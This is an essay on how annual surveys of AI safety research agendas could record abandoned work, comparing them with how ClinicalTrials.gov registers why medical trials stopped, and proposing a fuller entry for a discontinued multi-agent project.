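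Commenting on the 2024 edition, a reader proposed a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers edit shared files. Researchers would submit changes to their own entries, and the software would keep every earlier version. If a compiler deleted an entry, the history would show the deletion and its date, so readers could easily find entries dropped without notice. The compiler could attach a reason to the change, but would not have to write a useful one.

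Arb Research has since adopted part of this idea by publishing the code and data behind the 2025 edition. But a change history is useful only if readers can track each agenda from year to year, so each agenda would need an identification number that stayed the same when its name changed. Without one, comparing the files after a reorganisation like the one in 2025 would show dozens of deletions and additions, most of them caused by new headings.

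One reader proposed a different kind of survey, a deep review whose author would describe every agenda from one openly stated point of view and list the assumptions each one depends on. The reader admitted that the author would have to understand all the agendas well, and that the review would never become the standard survey. For stopped work, a list of assumptions would be valuable because a later reader could check which of them still looked doubtful. Another reader said they would have considered writing a deep review for their own use if the shallow one had not existed, and someone replied that the two serve different purposes. Leech's separate essay on 2025 is probably the closest the series has come to a deep review, but it is a commentary on the year.

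After the 2025 edition came out, the compilers told a reader that they were thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual", and promised to discuss the idea once they had recovered. In *Methodology*, a page on the edition's website, they write that they expect the list to become too large to compile by hand one day, and that by then they may have found something better than lists and posts.

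*The Guardrail*, a forum post by the developer of the website of the same name, describes software that collects new papers from arXiv every day, sorts them with a language model and picks out ten each week. Similar software could update the date of each agenda's latest paper with almost no effort. It couldn't record why work stopped, because a group that stops doesn't usually publish a paper to announce it.

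### How medical researchers record stopped trials

ClinicalTrials.gov is a public database where researchers register medical studies and report the results. If a trial stops early, its record can give the reason in a field called "Why Study Stopped?" *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (2015) describes this field as optional, available since February 2007, and limited to 160 characters. That is enough space for a useful reason. For example, an entry for DeepMind's decision on sparse autoencoders could read, "Simpler probes did better at spotting harmful prompts; team cut back in March 2025 but may return."

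Most researchers who formally end a trial fill in the registry field for why it stopped. Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues (2026) examined 367 terminated trials from university medical centres in Germany and California in *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov*. Two of the team sorted the reasons by hand.

| Reason in the registry | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
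| Too few participants | 177 | 48% |
| Other non-scientific reasons, such as money or logistics | 64 | 17% |
| Scientific reasons, such as futility or harm | 79 | 22% |
| Too vague to classify | 10 | 3% |
| None given | 37 | 10% |

About 87 per cent of the trials therefore had a usable reason, and about two-thirds had stopped for a reason that didn't count against the treatment. If the same were true of abandoned AI safety agendas, which nobody has measured, most of them would never have had a full test. One of the vague answers was "Protocol modification", so a completed field doesn't always explain why work stopped.

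*Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials* gives a much lower figure. It counts 57 of 139 trials as discontinued and reports a registry reason for only 24 of them, or 42 per cent. But 29 of the 57 had an "unknown" status, and only 28 were recorded as terminated or withdrawn. If all 24 reasons came from those 28 trials, 86 per cent of the formally ended trials had one, which is close to what Yerunkar and colleagues found. The difference would then come almost entirely from trials that stopped reporting without formally ending, as many agendas do.

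The researchers also emailed the main contact for the 24 unexplained trials where they could find an address, and got an explanation for two. For 13 of the remaining 22, they wrote to other investigators and got no replies. Compilers in AI safety should do better, since the field is small and they know many of the people in it. But they would be wise to ask as soon as an agenda disappears from the list, while the people involved can still be found and remember why the work stopped.

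A stated reason can also be incomplete. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, studied the reasons submitted for 28,561 stopped trials. They trained a language model on about 4,500 reasons sorted by hand, then used it to sort all of them. Too few participants was again the most common reason, at 37 per cent. Doubts about whether the treatment worked or was worth pursuing accounted for 7.6 per cent, and safety for 3.4 per cent. These figures cover only submitted reasons, so they don't show how often the field was blank. The sorting also depended partly on judgement. Three pairs of people sorting the same answers had agreement scores of 0.66 to 0.80, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

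The researchers then compared the stated reasons with independent evidence by checking whether genetic studies linked each drug's target to the disease, since drugs with such support are more likely to succeed. Trials that stopped because of negative results had 39 per cent lower odds of genetic support than other trials. Trials that stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic showed no difference, as expected, since the reason for stopping was unrelated to the drug.

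But trials that stopped for lack of participants also had weaker genetic support, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some of the people running these trials had lost confidence in the treatment, whatever reason they gave. Doctors and patients may also have been less willing to take part in a trial of an unpromising drug, in which case the stated reason was true but left out its cause. "The grant ended" could likewise leave out that a funder refused to renew it because the results were poor.

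A field for recording why a trial stopped also doesn't make people publish what they learned. Yerunkar and colleagues found results for 35 per cent of the terminated German trials, compared with 78 per cent of the completed ones. In California the figures were 72 and 87 per cent. A trial that stops early has less to report (the typical terminated German trial had enrolled 23 people), but its results could still help someone planning a similar trial.

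The comparison with AI safety fails in several ways. Researchers register a trial with a planned number of participants and an expected end date, so it is clear what stopping early means, but an agenda usually has neither. A trial also has a permanent number and a person or institution responsible for its record, and the registry keeps old versions, which Yerunkar and colleagues used to find when each trial's status changed. Nobody is responsible for the record of an agenda that five groups share under three different names.

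Grants are the closest thing AI safety has to registered clinical trials, since a grant usually has a named recipient, a purpose and an end date. Funders could ask each recipient for one public sentence on what happened to the work. Recipients who wanted another grant might blame circumstances, and the statements would not cover research that companies fund internally. They would still cover many of the small agendas that survey compilers most easily lose track of.

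The reviews could also borrow a distinction from a Chinese clinical trial registry. According to *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials*, the registry has one status for trials that the sponsor has halted but may restart, and another for trials that the drug authority has ended for good. The shallow reviews have only "known to be inactive", which covers both a pause and a permanent end.

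### A graveyard entry rewritten

The 2024 graveyard lists the Alignment of Complex Systems group's work on how language models interact, but gives no date, reason or successor. A fuller entry based only on the public record could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Study how language models influence each other, and work up to general hypotheses about large systems of them |
| Last activity | Live in November 2023, with about four staff and $300,000, but no outputs listed. Inactive by 29 December 2024. Exact end unknown |
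| Status | Inactive as a project of this group. Other researchers are working on similar questions |
| Source of the status | The compilers of the 2024 edition, who cite no statement from the group |
| Stated reason | None found. Jan Kulveit, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Ada Böhm were named on the project in 2023 and could be asked |
| Disputed points | Whether the work has restarted. The 2023 entry also lists a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky, with no evidence that it influenced the decision |
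| Successor | None named by the group. The nearest 2025 entries are "Theory for aligning multiple AIs" and "Tools for aligning multiple AIs" |
| What would justify reopening it | A statement from the group that its reason for stopping no longer applies, or good evidence that groups of models are easier to predict than single ones |

The source of the status is worth recording because the compilers probably had inside knowledge. Leech disclosed in 2023 that he often worked with the group, and its first announcement is among his LessWrong posts, under the name technicalities. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that the project had stopped, even without a link.

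The successor field records later work on the research question separately from the group's own project. The 2025 entry that names the group, "Theory for aligning multiple AIs", includes a paper by other researchers on how populations of language models develop shared conventions and collective biases. This is close to what the group had planned to study. A newcomer would do better to start with that paper than to revive a project that never had any listed results.

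The last field is the weakest. It should follow from the reason for stopping, since work that ended for lack of staff needs new staff, and work that ended because of a bad result needs an answer to that result. Without a reason, the entry can only be based on the project's original assumption. The group hoped that details would average out in large systems, making the whole easier to predict than its parts, so evidence for this would strengthen the case for trying again.

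The compilers could probably have learned why the project stopped by asking the group one question. Arb Research thanks Kulveit, who had worked on the project, for his help with the 2025 edition, so the compilers were in touch with him a year after the project entered the graveyard.

### Reasons to leave the reviews as they are

Many readers come to the reviews for current work. One commenter on the 2023 edition had been away from alignment for six months and wanted to set up a new research agenda. Someone from MATS, a training programme for new researchers, found the list useful for planning the summer of 2024. Neither asked for a history of work that had ended. Leech described even the first edition as "unreadably long" and expected people to search it for particular words.

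The compilers' time is a more serious constraint than length. They could put longer entries for stopped work on a separate page, but they would still have to write them, and that time might be better spent checking live entries. Some live entries do need checking, as the invented titles in AE Studio's entry show. Limited time is a good argument against investigating every old agenda in depth, but a weaker one against sending a short question about each of the roughly ten that drop out in a year.

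One reader objected to the reviews altogether, arguing that such a long list fools people into thinking there has been a lot of progress. In the 2024 edition, the compilers maintained that the review was worth doing but warned that "activity is not the same as progress". Better entries on stopped work would help with this problem, because readers could see how many of the previous year's agendas had ended and that few of those had produced an answer.

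The harder objection is that readers can come to treat a recorded reason as a final verdict. People can easily repeat a sentence from a survey without its date or qualifications, and "too slow" can soon become "doesn't work". Some reasons also go out of date. An approach that failed because the models of 2021 couldn't follow a long argument might deserve another attempt with better models. The compilers raised this possibility when they asked whether OpenAI's o1 was "the revenge of factored cognition". A newcomer who had read only that factored cognition had failed would have had no reason to revisit it.

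Listing an agenda as abandoned without a reason can discourage newcomers, just as a stated reason can, and it gives them nothing to check. If the entry included a dated reason, such as the models being too weak, a newcomer could check whether it still held. Recorded reasons do harm mainly when they have no date or source, or when later readers mistake an outsider's guess for the researchers' own account. A compiler who has heard only a rumour should leave the field empty, since a reader who finds no reason may still ask the researchers.
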